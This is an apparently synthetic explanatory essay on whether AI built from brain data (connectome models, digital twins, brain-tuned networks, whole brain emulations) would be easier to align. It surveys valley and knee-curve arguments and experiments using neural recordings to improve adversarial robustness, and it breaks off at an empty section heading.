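# Would AI derived from the brain be easier to align?

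## What is brain-derived AI, and what would "easier to align" mean?

Brain-derived AI is AI whose structure, parameters or training signal come in substantial part from measurements of brains. The source may be a connectome (a map of the neurons in a brain or brain region and the connections between them), recordings of neural activity, or an algorithm that researchers have worked out from both. Most current AI, including the large language models behind chatbots, is de novo AI, which engineers design and train without drawing on brain measurements.

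Suppose two developers build equally capable AI systems, each able to do the intellectual work of a skilled professional. One started with a network of random values and trained it on text, images and practice tasks, while the other built a network around data from human brains. Which system would be easier to make safe?

The condition of equal capability matters because a weaker system is less dangerous whether or not it is derived from the brain. The case in *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (Eth, 2017) rests partly on such a difference in capability. Eth expects a digital copy of a person to improve itself much more slowly than an AI built from scratch, which would give people time to stop it. That may be a good reason to prefer the copy, but the question here is about the systems' goals, not their speed or power.

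Alignment means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what its developers or humanity intend, including in situations nobody tested. The Transmitter's *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?* places it within AI safety, the broader effort to reduce harm from AI. Untested situations are the hard part, because developers can check a system's conduct only in the cases they think of. In all other cases, its conduct depends on how it generalises, which in turn depends on its prior, a built-in tendency to generalise from limited data in one way rather than another. If every husky in a set of training photographs stands on snow and every other dog on grass, "husky" and "snow" sort the pictures equally well, and the prior decides which rule the system learns.

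Two more terms come from Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who wrote the series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety*. His Learning Subsystem consists of the parts of the brain, chiefly the cortex, that he thinks start nearly blank and learn during life. He estimates that it makes up more than 90% of the brain. His Steering Subsystem is the hypothalamus and brainstem, which he thinks contain the innate drives that direct learning, such as the aversion to pain. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* compares the cortex, on this view, to an untrained neural network that is as ready to learn driving as language. Social instincts, the innate reactions that make other people's feelings and opinions matter to us, would belong to the Steering Subsystem. If Byrnes is right, a copy of the cortex alone would learn the way humans do but lack human drives.

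### Four ways to use brain data

The most literal approach is to copy the wiring. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, did this for the circuits a fruit fly uses to detect motion. They took the connections among 64 cell types, and the number of synapses in each connection, from the connectome. They used data on neurotransmitters and receptors to determine whether each connection excites or inhibits. A connectome does not record how quickly a neuron responds, its resting voltage or the strength of a single synapse, so they left those as free parameters. They assumed that cells of the same type share the same values, so a model with 45,669 neurons and 1,513,231 connections had only 734 free parameters.

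They then trained the model to estimate optic flow, the direction and speed at which each part of a video image moves. The training used no recordings of neural activity, but the model's predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies. For all 32 cell types whose preference for brightening or dimming light is known, the median response across the trained models showed the correct preference.

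To separate the effect of the wiring from that of training, Lappalainen and colleagues also tested models with the fly's wiring but random free parameters. These models still predicted well whether a cell prefers brightening or dimming, but predicted poorly which direction of motion it prefers. When the researchers trained 50 models from the same connectome, they got a variety of parameter settings. *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model* (2026) notes that individual models can deviate from the known properties of the fly's cells.

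Other projects copy wiring much more loosely. The network in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) keeps the connections of a whole fly connectome but trains the strength of each one separately, and it learns tasks such as adding 38 and 45. At the other extreme, *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) describes a fly model with no training. Some of its pathways carry signals as they should, but others fail because a wiring diagram doesn't include an electrical synapse or ongoing neural activity that they depend on.

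Researchers can also ignore the wiring and train a model on recordings of neural activity to predict how a brain region responds to new stimuli. Such a model is called a digital twin. *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025) describes one made by fitting an ordinary deep network to recordings from mouse visual cortex. The twin reproduces how much neurons fire when the animal sees a given video, but training determines the steps between video and response, and those steps need not resemble the ones in the animal.

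A third use of brain data is to add it to the training of an ordinary network. *BrainWavLM* (2025) shows the mechanics with a speech network and with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures activity in small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. People listen to speech in the scanner, and the network processes the same audio. A linear map then turns the state of one of the network's layers into a predicted brain image for each moment. Training minimises

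$$L(w, a) = -\frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \rho(y_t, \hat{y}_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the measured brain image at moment $t$, $\hat{y}_t$ the predicted one, $T$ the number of moments, and $\rho$ the correlation between the two images across voxels. The loss falls as the predicted images come to resemble the measured ones. Training adjusts the linear map ($a$) and also the weights of the speech network itself ($w$), and this second adjustment is how brain data gets into the network.

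*Brain-tuning Improves Generalizability and Efficiency of Brain Alignment in Speech Models* (2025) applies a similar method to several people's scans at once. It reports a fivefold cut in the fMRI data required, up to 50% higher "brain alignment", and better performance on tasks that involve meaning. "Brain alignment" here means how accurately a model's internal states predict brain responses. It is a form of representational alignment, which is the degree to which a model and people or brains treat the same things as similar. A system could score highly on it while pursuing goals that nobody intended.

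Other data has already shaped most of such a network, so brain data has only a small influence on it. *How Much is Brain Data Worth for Machine Learning?* (Pitkow, 2026) describes the gains in performance and robustness from neural recordings as modest. The paper uses a simplified linear model to derive an exchange rate between brain data and ordinary training examples. The rate depends on how closely the brain signal relates to the task, how noisy each kind of data is, and how much brain data the developer already has.

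In the last approach, researchers use the measurements to identify a learning algorithm or a drive, rewrite it in code, and then discard the measurements. *Algorithmic insights on continual learning from fruit flies* (2021) starts from the way flies learn to link odours with behaviour. Artificial networks that learn one task after another tend to forget the earlier ones, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The fly-based algorithm forgets less than several alternatives, including the classic perceptron learning rule. It takes two design principles from the fly, sparse coding and partial freezing. In sparse coding, each odour activates only a few neurons. In partial freezing, new learning changes some connections and leaves others fixed.

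Some algorithms borrow even less from the brain. The fly's sense of smell also inspired FlyHash, an algorithm for finding similar items in a large collection. Ryali, Hopfield and colleagues (2020) point out in *Bio-Inspired Hashing for Unsupervised Similarity Search* that FlyHash uses random connections and cannot learn from data. They built a successor with a biologically plausible learning rule, and it outperformed earlier methods.

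These examples extract ways of processing information. Extracting a drive is a less developed idea. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) proposes inferring the brain's reward functions as one way to use neuroscience to make AI safer, but describes many of its proposals as embryonic.

### Between de novo AI and whole brain emulation

Brain-derived systems range widely between de novo AI and whole brain emulation. A whole brain emulation is a program that reproduces a particular person's brain closely enough to behave as that person would over long periods. Eth uses the term "neuromorphic AI" for the middle of the range, where systems copy key features of the brain's organisation without copying any individual brain. A simulation of a generic human brain would fall between neuromorphic AI and an emulation. Byrnes's "brain-like AGI" is a neuromorphic system with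 general capability, built on learning principles similar to the brain's.

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* requires a whole brain emulation to behave "truly as a human", even over long timescales. It defines a partial brain emulation much more broadly, as anything that embodies some of what makes human brains powerful, even a very accurate long-term simulation of one neuron. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* contrasts an emulation with a model based on a person's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, the model would probably invent something plausible, whereas an emulation would find the memory or report that it was missing. The same report calls a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons in the original. This threshold only counts neurons, so a model could meet it without behaving like the person.

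The fly circuit of Lappalainen and colleagues is a partial emulation that copies the fly's wiring. The mouse digital twin reproduces a brain region's responses but not its wiring. The fly-based learning algorithm is neuromorphic in a narrow sense, and the speech networks are close to de novo AI. A developer could combine all of these approaches, so asking what a system copies from the brain is more informative than asking how brain-like it is overall.

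Claims of complete copies need the same scrutiny. The company Eon Systems says it has connected an emulation of more than 125,000 fly neurons to a simulated body, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. The company had published code for the brain model, which builds on earlier academic work, but not for the connection to the body. After a later wave of online demonstrations with fly connectomes, Mineault (2026) wrote in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies". Most of the demonstrations whose source he could find did not run the full loop from sensation to movement. The fly that appeared to play a video game had been overtrained on one track and made little use of visual input.

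### Three meanings of "easier to align"

"Easier to align" could mean that brain-derived AI starts with better values, that it generalises as people do, or that we can inspect and predict it better. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Eth argues that a whole brain emulation of a person would have compassion and other human values, to the extent that the person had them, while a neuromorphic system would not automatically have these safeguards. Byrnes argues in a comment on *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* that if humans can be nice, then a sufficiently human-like AGI can be nice too. This establishes that a nice AGI is possible, but not how likely it is. Mineault and colleagues acknowledge that humans wage war, favour their own groups and often fail to cooperate across social boundaries, and for that reason they recommend copying selected properties of the brain.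 "Better values" therefore has to mean better values than a developer building AI from scratch would otherwise get, which is a much lower standard than having good values.

The claim about generalisation concerns how a system handles something new. In an example from The Transmitter, an image classifier correctly labels a photograph of a chihuahua, but confidently labels the dog a microwave after someone adds a little targeted noise. People are not fooled by such noise, and they are also good at working out what someone meant by an ambiguous instruction. Both abilities would help with safety, but a network that sees as people do may still misread what they want.

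The position paper *Bounded Alignment* (2025) argues that more brain-like systems would be less alien, so people could analyse, understand and train them in familiar ways. Neuroscientists have spent decades studying tangled biological networks and could apply their methods to such a system's internal workings. People are also used to judging other people by their behaviour, and Eth suggests that psychology and psychiatry could help to detect antisocial tendencies in an emulation. This psychological approach requires something close to a whole person, because a copy of only part of the visual cortex would have no antisocial tendencies to detect.

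Some of these claims can be true while others are false. A faithful emulation of a cruel person would generalise as people do, and those who knew the person might predict its behaviour quite well, but its values would be bad. A neuromorphic system might have a sympathetic drive that its developers chose carefully and still be too complicated for them to inspect.

The de novo AI used for comparison also changes over time. Language models learn from human writing, and Byrnes describes them as a kind of low-fidelity emulation of what people already know. To make a system easier to align than these models, brain data has to contribute something that the writing does not.

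No generally capable brain-derived system exists, so nobody can compare the two developers' systems, and all the evidence is indirect. Researchers can already test how small models of vision and speech generalise, and they can inspect the inner workings of a model fly circuit. They have much less evidence about values, because people chose the objective of every working system described above, whether that was estimating motion, adding numbers or matching a brain scan. Evidence about inherited values has to come from neuroscience and from the behaviour of people and other animals.

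A direct test is probably a long way off. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* estimates that new methods could map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million, and predicts that the first human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades. Its author took up the subject hoping that transferring human thought and behaviour into AI would bring it closer to human values, but he is now less certain of this because AI is developing so fast.

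## Why might a partial copy of the brain be less safe than either a full copy or a design from scratch?

According to the valley argument, as a design comes closer to the human brain, safety first falls and then rises, so a system halfway between AI designed from scratch and a whole brain emulation is more dangerous than either. One might instead expect safety to rise steadily, because each copied feature makes the system a little more like a person.

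If the argument is right, it applies to almost everything researchers could build from brain data in the near future. Experts surveyed in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) did not expect whole brain emulations soon, citing the limits of brain scanning and computing hardware, and past projects that fell short of their ambitions. They thought emulations, if anyone ever creates them, would probably come in the distant future or after artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. They also noted that researchers still know very little about how to build neuromorphic systems.

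### From the Singularity Summit to Bostrom

Many of the people who worried about AI in the late 2000s hoped that emulation would come first. Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, reports an informal poll of workshop participants at the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority thought whole brain emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. Salamon considers three ways it could help, all of which require emulating a whole working person rather than part of a brain. Developers could use existing knowledge of psychology to choose whom to emulate, and could design institutions that give emulations good incentives. Emulations could run fast and in many copies, which would make it easier to monitor later, less human AI. They could also do much more thinking per unit of computing power, so the designers of later AI could rely more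 on theory and less on brute force.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, commented that everyone at the workshops after a Singularity Summit wished that uploads, or emulated people, could arrive before AGI. He did not think a high-fidelity upload would be untrustworthy, but he worried that the neuroscience behind uploads would let somebody build neuromorphic AI first. Such a system would have had no human upbringing and would lack faithful copies of human emotions.

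A later workshop, held after the 2011 summit, turned this kind of worry into advice. The group's best guess, quoted in the online discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*, was that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology. The deciding reason was that work on emulation would probably bring superintelligence sooner. The group had little confidence in the alternative either, putting the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if AI designed from scratch came first.

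One participant in that discussion doubted that neuromorphic AI would come before emulation, arguing that getting from simulated neurons to neuromorphic AI is about as hard as getting from transistors to ordinary AI. The reply was that neurons, unlike transistors, are already suited to producing intelligence, that the brain is a working example of how to arrange them, and that some of its subsystems are simpler than the whole. These points make it likely that researchers will copy parts of the brain before the whole, but they don't show that any of those parts will be generally capable.

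According to Eth, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) ranks neuromorphic AI as the most dangerous of the three routes. It is messier than de novo AI, which makes it harder to align, and it lacks the compassion and other values that an emulation would take from a particular person. Bostrom is less decided about the other two routes, but he seems to prefer de novo AI. He reasons that de novo AI will eventually be the most powerful, so a world that begins with emulations will have to survive a second dangerous transition later. His preference doesn't imply that emulations would have worse values.

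Bostrom argued in The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* that the problem with neuromorphic AI is that developers could succeed without knowing why the design works. He compared this to copying a classmate's exam answers. He wanted the first developers of human-level AI to understand their system well enough to prove theorems about its behaviour as it became more intelligent. Working from mathematical first principles would push them towards that understanding.

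He also expected cruder emulation to arrive before faithful emulation and to produce a "distorted human-ish mind". He thought the effort would probably lead to neuromorphic AI even earlier. The dangers differ because a neuromorphic system might have no human motives, while a distorted emulation might have them in the wrong proportions.

Bostrom also gave a reason why developers might stop too early. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his book, he noted that an emulation might need higher fidelity to inherit human values than to do useful work. A company could then have something to sell well before it had a faithful copy of anyone. In Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds work on AI risk, suggests that there might be an "uncanny valley" of highly capable emulations that aren't quite human. He asks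 what would happen if giving up some humanity brought another advantage. Developers who had already made a faithful emulation might then have a reason to alter it.

LessWrong's *Neuromorphic AI*, a short definition page last edited in December 2024, still describes neuromorphic AI as less safe than either alternative. It gives the same two reasons, that neuromorphic AI copies human values less well than an emulation does and that it lacks the cleaner design that might allow theoretical guarantees.

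### Eth's J-curve

Eth turned the ranking into a graph that plots an AGI's expected safety against its similarity to the human brain. The curve is the sum of two effects.

The first effect lowers safety, because a more brain-like AGI tends to be messier and therefore harder to align to whatever values its developers choose. Eth describes the brain as messy in several ways. Computation takes place inside the bodies and branches of neurons as well as between neurons. Neurons use around 10 common neurotransmitters and 200 less common chemical signals, and they can influence each other through local electric fields without a synapse. A developer who wanted to change one goal in such a system would first have to find out which of these processes the goal depends on.

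The second effect raises safety only near the right-hand end of the graph, where an AGI is especially similar to the brain. Such an AGI already contains human values, so nobody has to install them.

Adding the two effects gives a J-shaped curve that starts at a moderate height, dips, and ends higher than it began. Eth does not think the copy has to be perfect, because the brain tolerates small disturbances and he expects an emulation to tolerate minor mistakes too. He sees no reason to expect the same of de novo AI. He acknowledges that sorting AGI into three types is a simplification.

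*AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) shares the concern about partial copies, noting that a neuromorphic AGI may lack the safeguards of an exact copy. It adds that even a full copy of a person might behave less morally than the original, because its surroundings and abilities would be very different.

### What the shape depends on

Eth gives no equation. The following formula is an illustration with invented numbers, not his own, but it shows which assumptions produce the valley:

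$$S = (1 - x) + 1.5\,x^k$$

Here $S$ is safety and $x$ is likeness to the brain, from 0 for de novo AI to 1 for a whole brain emulation. $(1 - x)$ represents how easily developers can understand the system and give it the values they choose, and $1.5\,x^k$ represents inherited human values. The factor 1.5 reflects Eth's view that a full copy is safer than de novo AI.

The exponent $k$ determines how late human values appear as a system approaches a full copy. If a system is halfway there ($x = 0.5$), it has about 6% of the safety that a full copy gets from human values when $k = 4$, and about 71% when $k = 0.5$.

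| $k$ | Lowest safety | Likeness at the lowest point | Likeness at which safety is back to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | never falls below 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0 | never falls below 1 |

With $k = 4$, safety falls from 1 for the de novo design to about 0.59, then rises to 1.5 for a full copy. A project on this curve has to get about 87% of the way to a full copy before its system is as safe as the de novo design it replaced. With $k = 0.5$, safety instead rises to about 1.56 near $x = 0.56$ and then falls slightly to 1.5, so a partial copy near that peak is a little safer than a full one.

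The valley can also disappear while $k$ stays at 4. Suppose de novo AI is already so opaque that copying the brain doesn't make it any more so. The first term is then a low constant, say 0.2, and safety rises continuously from 0.2 to 1.7. If de novo AI keeps a small advantage, so that the first term is $0.2(1 - x)$, a shallow valley remains. Safety dips from 0.2 to about 0.15 and recovers by the halfway point.

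If the valley disappeared in this way, partial copies would no longer be worse than the alternative, but mainly because the alternative had turned out to be worse than Bostrom hoped. A system near the left-hand end would still be unsafe.

### The knee curve

A critic of whole brain emulation research has made a newer version of the argument, which concerns research programmes more than finished systems. The critic describes a "knee curve" in which solving nearly all the problems of emulation would do a great deal of good, but solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad.

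The critic argues that progress will come in pieces because some parts of the brain are harder to study than others. Some areas are harder to reach, some cell types are rare, and some processes take hours or days while others take milliseconds. A useful AI system needs fewer of the pieces than a whole person does, so powerful partial emulations will come before complete ones. Other AI developers will then use the algorithms, or the methods for finding them, to build more capable AI. The critic admits that a project could in theory collect no brain data for most of its duration and then get everything at once, but considers this very unlikely.

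The critic rejects several possible ways around the problem. A secret project would have to avoid leaks through many years of difficult research. A project that tried to copy the brain without understanding it would still create tools that could copy a small piece of cortex. Researchers could also model only the fast electrical signals and leave out the slower changes behind learning. The result might behave accurately for up to half a minute, but it could not form new concepts or long-term memories, and the critic doubts that it would be much more useful than a language model.

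Eth is more hopeful that researchers can cross the valley. He argues that neuromorphic AI needs more conceptual understanding, while emulation needs more detail and probably more computing power, so tools that supply detail could help emulation more. He suggests nanoscale neural probes, which would record activity inside living neurons and synapses. He supports speeding up emulation only if this doesn't make neuromorphic AI more likely to arrive first. But the probes would also help people who wanted to copy only a piece of cortex, so the critic's objection to copying without understanding applies to the probes too.

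The critic is right that the most valuable result is also the hardest to reach. Mineault and colleagues report that a workshop identified emulation as potentially the most impactful neuroscience-related approach to AI safety, but also the least technically feasible. The knee curve, however, is mostly about timing. It could be correct even if a partial emulation were as well aligned as an equally capable system designed from scratch, because the knowledge used to build the emulation could still bring dangerous AI sooner. That would be a reason not to do the research, but it doesn't show which of two equally capable systems would be easier to align.

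### Filling the gaps with machine learning

Another part of the critic's case does concern alignment. No one can measure everything in a human brain. The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 predicts that recordings of human brain activity at the level of single cells will remain out of reach, probably permanently, for physical and ethical reasons. Developers could instead copy what the data shows and train the rest until the whole system works. Eth expected something similar of neuromorphic AI, whose builders could replace a part of the brain they didn't understand with a different algorithm that does the same job.

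The critic argues that each trained part that replaces a copied one weakens the reason for trusting an emulation, which was supposed to be safe because it was a copy of a human. Training is also likely to improve ability more than likeness to humans, because it is easier to find an algorithm that works than the one people use, and easier to measure whether a system is useful than whether it is humane. Training on human behaviour may not solve this, because a system can learn to imitate people fairly well without generalising as they do.

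The fly model of Lappalainen and colleagues is a small example of filling gaps through training, and different runs settled on different values. Several settings may be equally acceptable for a circuit that detects motion. An emulated person could differ, because many settings might produce a competent mind but far fewer would preserve the character that made the person trustworthy.

The critic illustrates the danger with an emulation that is just like a human over 30 seconds and then slowly diverges. Its developers have copied the brain's fast activity accurately, but they have used trained algorithms in place of the slower processes by which experience changes neurons. These algorithms learn about as well as human neurons but not in the same way. The emulation would respond as the original person would in a short conversation, but over weeks of work it would form concepts and habits through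 a process that no human has and gradually become a more alien intelligence. Developers who tested it only in short sessions would miss the change.

People's values change as they learn, and developers know something about how they usually change. That knowledge would no longer be a reliable guide if a partial copy of the brain learned in a different way. The different learning process would not necessarily lead to bad values, and nobody has built such a system.

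The example is good evidence that an emulation with trained gaps is probably less safe than a complete one. It is weaker evidence that such an emulation is less safe than a de novo system. Every part of a de novo system is trained or designed without brain measurements, and replacing some of those parts with human ones might help. To show that this makes the system worse, the valley argument has to rely again on messiness, and on the claim that a mixture of human and artificial parts is harder to align than an artificial system alone.

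### Two assumptions

The valley argument therefore assumes that human values appear only when a copy of the brain is nearly complete, and that people can understand AI designed from scratch well enough to choose its values. Anyone who thinks partial copies would be easier to align has to dispute at least one of these assumptions.

The critic argues that humane values would arrive late in the copying of a brain, because humane behaviour may depend on many of the brain's features. If losing any one of them can ruin a person's values, an emulation with only half of them is no more humane for having them. Ability seems to require fewer features. The critic considers it very unlikely that goodness and ability are so tightly linked that anything useful researchers made would be basically human. But the critic admits that the examples of missing features are fanciful. Real cases of people with unusual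 brains would be better evidence, and they might show that some losses leave a person's values largely intact.

Researchers could copy human values earlier if those values depend on a fairly small part of the brain that can be copied separately, such as Byrnes's proposed Steering Subsystem. But a small part may still be hard to understand, and researchers may work out how the cortex learns long before they understand the brain's drives.

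A partial copy of the brain might also be easier to make safe even if it didn't inherit human values. *AGI Safety Literature Review* describes a proposal that favours neuromorphic designs because people already know a lot about human drives. Developers could use that knowledge to anticipate dangers and plan a good training programme. The system's drives would have to be similar to ours for this to work, but they wouldn't have to be good.

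Today's de novo AI is less legible than the kind Bostrom had in mind when he compared it with neuromorphic AI, which was a system that programmers would work out mathematically. In the same article, he also objected to methods that rely on large amounts of computing power, such as genetic algorithms, which improve programs by repeated variation and selection. He considered them undesirable for the same reason as neuromorphic AI, because they could succeed before anyone fully understood the result. Developers of today's language models train very large networks with a great deal of computing power and study afterwards what the networks have learned. By Bostrom's criterion, these models belong with the methods he wanted to avoid.

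Some of the original contrast may survive, since developers understand a language model's architecture and training procedure even where they don't understand what it has learned. But the hope for proofs was already uncertain in 2018, when *AGI Safety Literature Review* cited the view that it will be hard to prove properties of any type of AGI. The review leaves open whether mathematical guarantees will ever justify more confidence than people could place in an emulation or a neuromorphic system. The valley would therefore disappear if a brain-derived system were no harder to understand than a large trained network.

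### Which parts matter

Which part of the brain developers copy may matter most, but the graph and the formula both reduce likeness to the brain to a single quantity. Suppose likeness means the share of the brain that developers have copied. By Byrnes's estimate of the Learning Subsystem's size, a perfect copy of it would score above 0.9 but have no innate human drives. A perfect copy of the Steering Subsystem, attached to an ordinary artificial network, would score below 0.1 but have all of them. With $k = 4$, the formula would rate the first system as safer than de novo AI and the second as slightly less safe. If human values depend mainly on the drives, the formula puts the two systems in the wrong order.

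*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) describes a neuromorphic AI that has human patterns of cognition but lacks human motivations, which could make it harder to ensure that its goals are safe. This warning is more precise than one about partial copies in general, because it identifies what is missing.

A simulation of a generic human brain is also hard to place on the single axis, because it might contain every type of circuit, including the drives, and still not reproduce anyone's memories or character. Its values would depend heavily on what happened to it after its developers switched it on, which is why Yudkowsky mentioned upbringing as well as emotions. An upload already has the effects of an upbringing, but the developers of a generic brain would have to provide one.

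It would be better to measure separately how much of the brain's learning ability and how much of its innate motivation these systems have. The dangerous systems are those with high learning ability but missing or distorted human motivation. A project could produce such a system by copying the cortex first, or avoid doing so by copying the drives first. It is not known whether human drives would work as they do in people if the system learning from them were not a human cortex.

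## Does training on brain recordings give a system human-like priors?

A partial copy of the brain might lack human drives and still generalise as people do. Mineault and colleagues note that people perform robustly even in conditions very different from their past experience, and attribute this to the brain's architecture and learning algorithms. Noise like that in the chihuahua photograph doesn't fool people, so the researchers expect a network fitted to brain activity to be harder to fool too.

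If this works, developers could copy a useful human trait from a small part of the brain. Partial copies would gain that trait before they inherited any values, so Eth's safety curve would not have to fall as soon as a design became more brain-like.

Developers already train AI on human behaviour, which is much easier to collect than brain data. The argument for using brain recordings is that a system trained on behaviour might imitate people without generalising as they do, a worry the critic of emulation research shares. Recordings contain information about how a person reached an answer, so Mineault and colleagues classify training on them as process supervision, which rewards a model for its intermediate steps as well as its result. They expect it to help most with things people can't easily explain or label, such as moral judgement and social intuition.

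### How the training works

Li, Brendel, Tolias and colleagues (2019) tried the idea with mice in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*. They showed awake mice 5,100 greyscale photographs for half a second each and recorded about 8,000 neurons at a time in the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. They repeated 100 of the photographs ten times to find out which neurons responded reliably.

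The researchers then measured how similarly the mouse's brain responded to different photographs. For each photograph, they listed the responses of all the neurons and gave the reliable ones more weight. They then subtracted the average response and scaled the list so that its squared values added up to one. To calculate a similarity score for two photographs, they multiplied the two lists neuron by neuron and added up the results. The score is close to 1 if the photographs produce the same pattern of activity and negative if they produce opposite patterns.

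A mouse's neurons respond differently each time it sees the same photograph, so similarity scores from single viewings are very noisy. Li and colleagues therefore trained a small network to predict the neural responses and calculated similarity scores from its predictions. These scores correlated at 0.73 with the scores from repeated viewings, compared with 0.39 for scores from single viewings.

Finally, they trained a standard image-recognition network on two tasks at once. It had to sort small pictures into ten categories, and it also had to find the same pairs of photographs similar as the mouse's brain did. Training minimised

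$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha\left[\operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{network}}_{ij}) - \operatorname{arctanh}(S^{\text{brain}}_{ij})\right]^2$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is the penalty for wrong categories, $S_{ij}$ is the similarity of photographs $i$ and $j$, and $\alpha$ sets how much the brain data counts. The arctanh function stretches the scale near 1 and −1, so that errors there cost more. The second term shapes the network's internal states without telling it what any photograph shows. Training could spread the match over five layers, but it usually settled on one, typically near the start of the network.

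The researchers then tested the network on pictures with added noise. At the highest noise level, it classified about 50% of them correctly, while the same network trained without brain data managed about 20%. Training on brain data slightly reduced accuracy on clean pictures.

The researchers also measured how much an attacker had to change a picture before the network mislabelled it. The median change, measured by the most altered pixel, rose from 0.0025 to 0.0034 with the mouse data. A random similarity matrix raised it to 0.0030, so roughly half of the gain didn't depend on which pictures the mouse's brain responded to similarly. Adversarial training, in which developers train a network on attacked pictures with the correct labels, reached 0.029, more than eight times the result with mouse data. However, that method takes a lot of computation and protects less well against kinds of attack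 that the training didn't include.

### From mice to monkeys

*Towards robust vision by multi-task learning on monkey visual cortex* (Safarani, Nix and colleagues, 2021), which Tolias also worked on, used macaques, whose vision is closer to ours than a mouse's is. The researchers recorded 458 V1 neurons in two awake macaques that viewed 24,075 images. As in the mouse experiment, they first trained a model to predict the recordings. They then trained a second network both to classify images and to reproduce the predicted responses, using the same early layers for both tasks.

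The researchers trained the network only on clean images, then tested it on 14 kinds of distortion at five levels of severity. It was more robust than the ordinary network to nine of the 14 kinds. The gains came mainly from noise, blur and digital distortions, and robustness to weather effects did not improve overall. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the neural responses so that they no longer matched the images. This is better evidence that the brain data mattered than the mouse experiment gave, because random data had helped in that experiment.

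Safarani and colleagues also tested whether this kind of training can transfer robustness at all. They replaced the monkey with an artificial network trained on distorted images, and recorded its responses to clean images only. A second network trained to match those responses became nearly as robust as the first in most tests. Robustness can therefore transfer from one system to another through responses to clean images, but the monkey data transferred less of it. The researchers acknowledge that their networks remain far behind human vision.

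V1 mostly handles simple features such as edges. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023) used recordings from the macaque inferior temporal cortex, a later area that represents whole objects. According to Mineault and colleagues, the recordings covered 188 neurons and 2,880 images, and accuracy under two types of attack rose by 20.9% and 13.3%. On a different set of photographs, accuracy rose by 11.1% and 9.6%. The attacks on the second set had different strengths, so the new images may not fully explain the smaller gains.

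These are large improvements for so few neurons. But the networks in the comparison had no defence against attack, and a safety-conscious developer would use one.

### Does the benefit come from the brain?

Adding a second task can improve a network even if the task has nothing to do with brains. In *Improving the Accuracy and Robustness of CNNs* (2022), which used recordings from anaesthetised monkeys, shuffled recordings improved accuracy about as much as real ones, but the real ones gave better protection against attacks. Gains in accuracy on clean images are therefore poor evidence that a network has inherited a prior, while gains in robustness are somewhat better evidence.

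Even the gains in robustness may come partly from networks relying less on fine detail, which helps because many attacks add fine speckle to an image. *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data* (2024) replaced the brain's similarity scores with scores calculated directly from the pixels. This also made networks more robust, mainly against fine-grained changes. Safarani and colleagues had found that a change in sensitivity to fine detail didn't fully account for the behaviour of their network trained on monkey recordings. That network also put more emphasis on the edges of the main object in a scene. The brain data may have contributed something extra, but part of its effect can probably be achieved without recordings.

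A network can also become more robust without becoming more similar to the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with two areas of the macaque visual system. They were no more similar to the monkey's brain than ordinary networks were. They had also become less similar to the ordinary networks, so adversarial training had led them to a solution that differed from both the ordinary networks' and the monkey's. The title of *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) makes the corresponding point about people. A developer who wants a network that is hard to fool may not need brain data, and such a network may still group things in ways that people wouldn't.

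The premise that brains are more robust than artificial networks is also uncertain, at least for individual brain areas. *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust* (2022) raises the possibility that adversarially trained networks already match the robustness of the corresponding neurons. People could still be harder to fool than these networks if their robustness depends on several brain areas working together, but then copying the responses of one area wouldn't transfer that robustness.

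Mineault and colleagues ran simulations to see how much brain data could add to adversarial training, the best existing defence against adversarial attacks. In place of a brain, they used a robust artificial network as the teacher, because it can supply unlimited data without noise. With the smallest training set, a student network trained only on labels was 45% accurate under attack. Matching the teacher's internal similarities raised this to 62%, but adversarial training reached 68%. Combining the two methods improved on adversarial training alone by at most one percentage point, a gain that a developer could also get by roughly doubling the computing power.

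A second simulation added noise to the teacher's internal activity, as in real recordings. The benefit shrank and eventually vanished. This agrees with the mouse experiment, where raw recordings didn't give the same boost as predictions from a model.

They see only "a rather narrow *direct* path" from neural data to more robust AI. They have no theory of why the method works, and they think one of the most important gaps is that researchers have measured responses mainly to clean images. Recordings made while an animal looks at adversarial images would show how its brain represents them, which is what a developer needs to know. They are more optimistic that understanding robust vision could inspire new algorithms.

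Pitkow, who also worked on the mouse experiment, has since begun to work out some of the theory. The linear model behind his exchange rate also shows conditions under which brain data can substantially improve performance when the test data differs from the training data. The improvement comes from learned invariances, meaning that the network learns from the brain data which changes to ignore.

### What a digital twin learns

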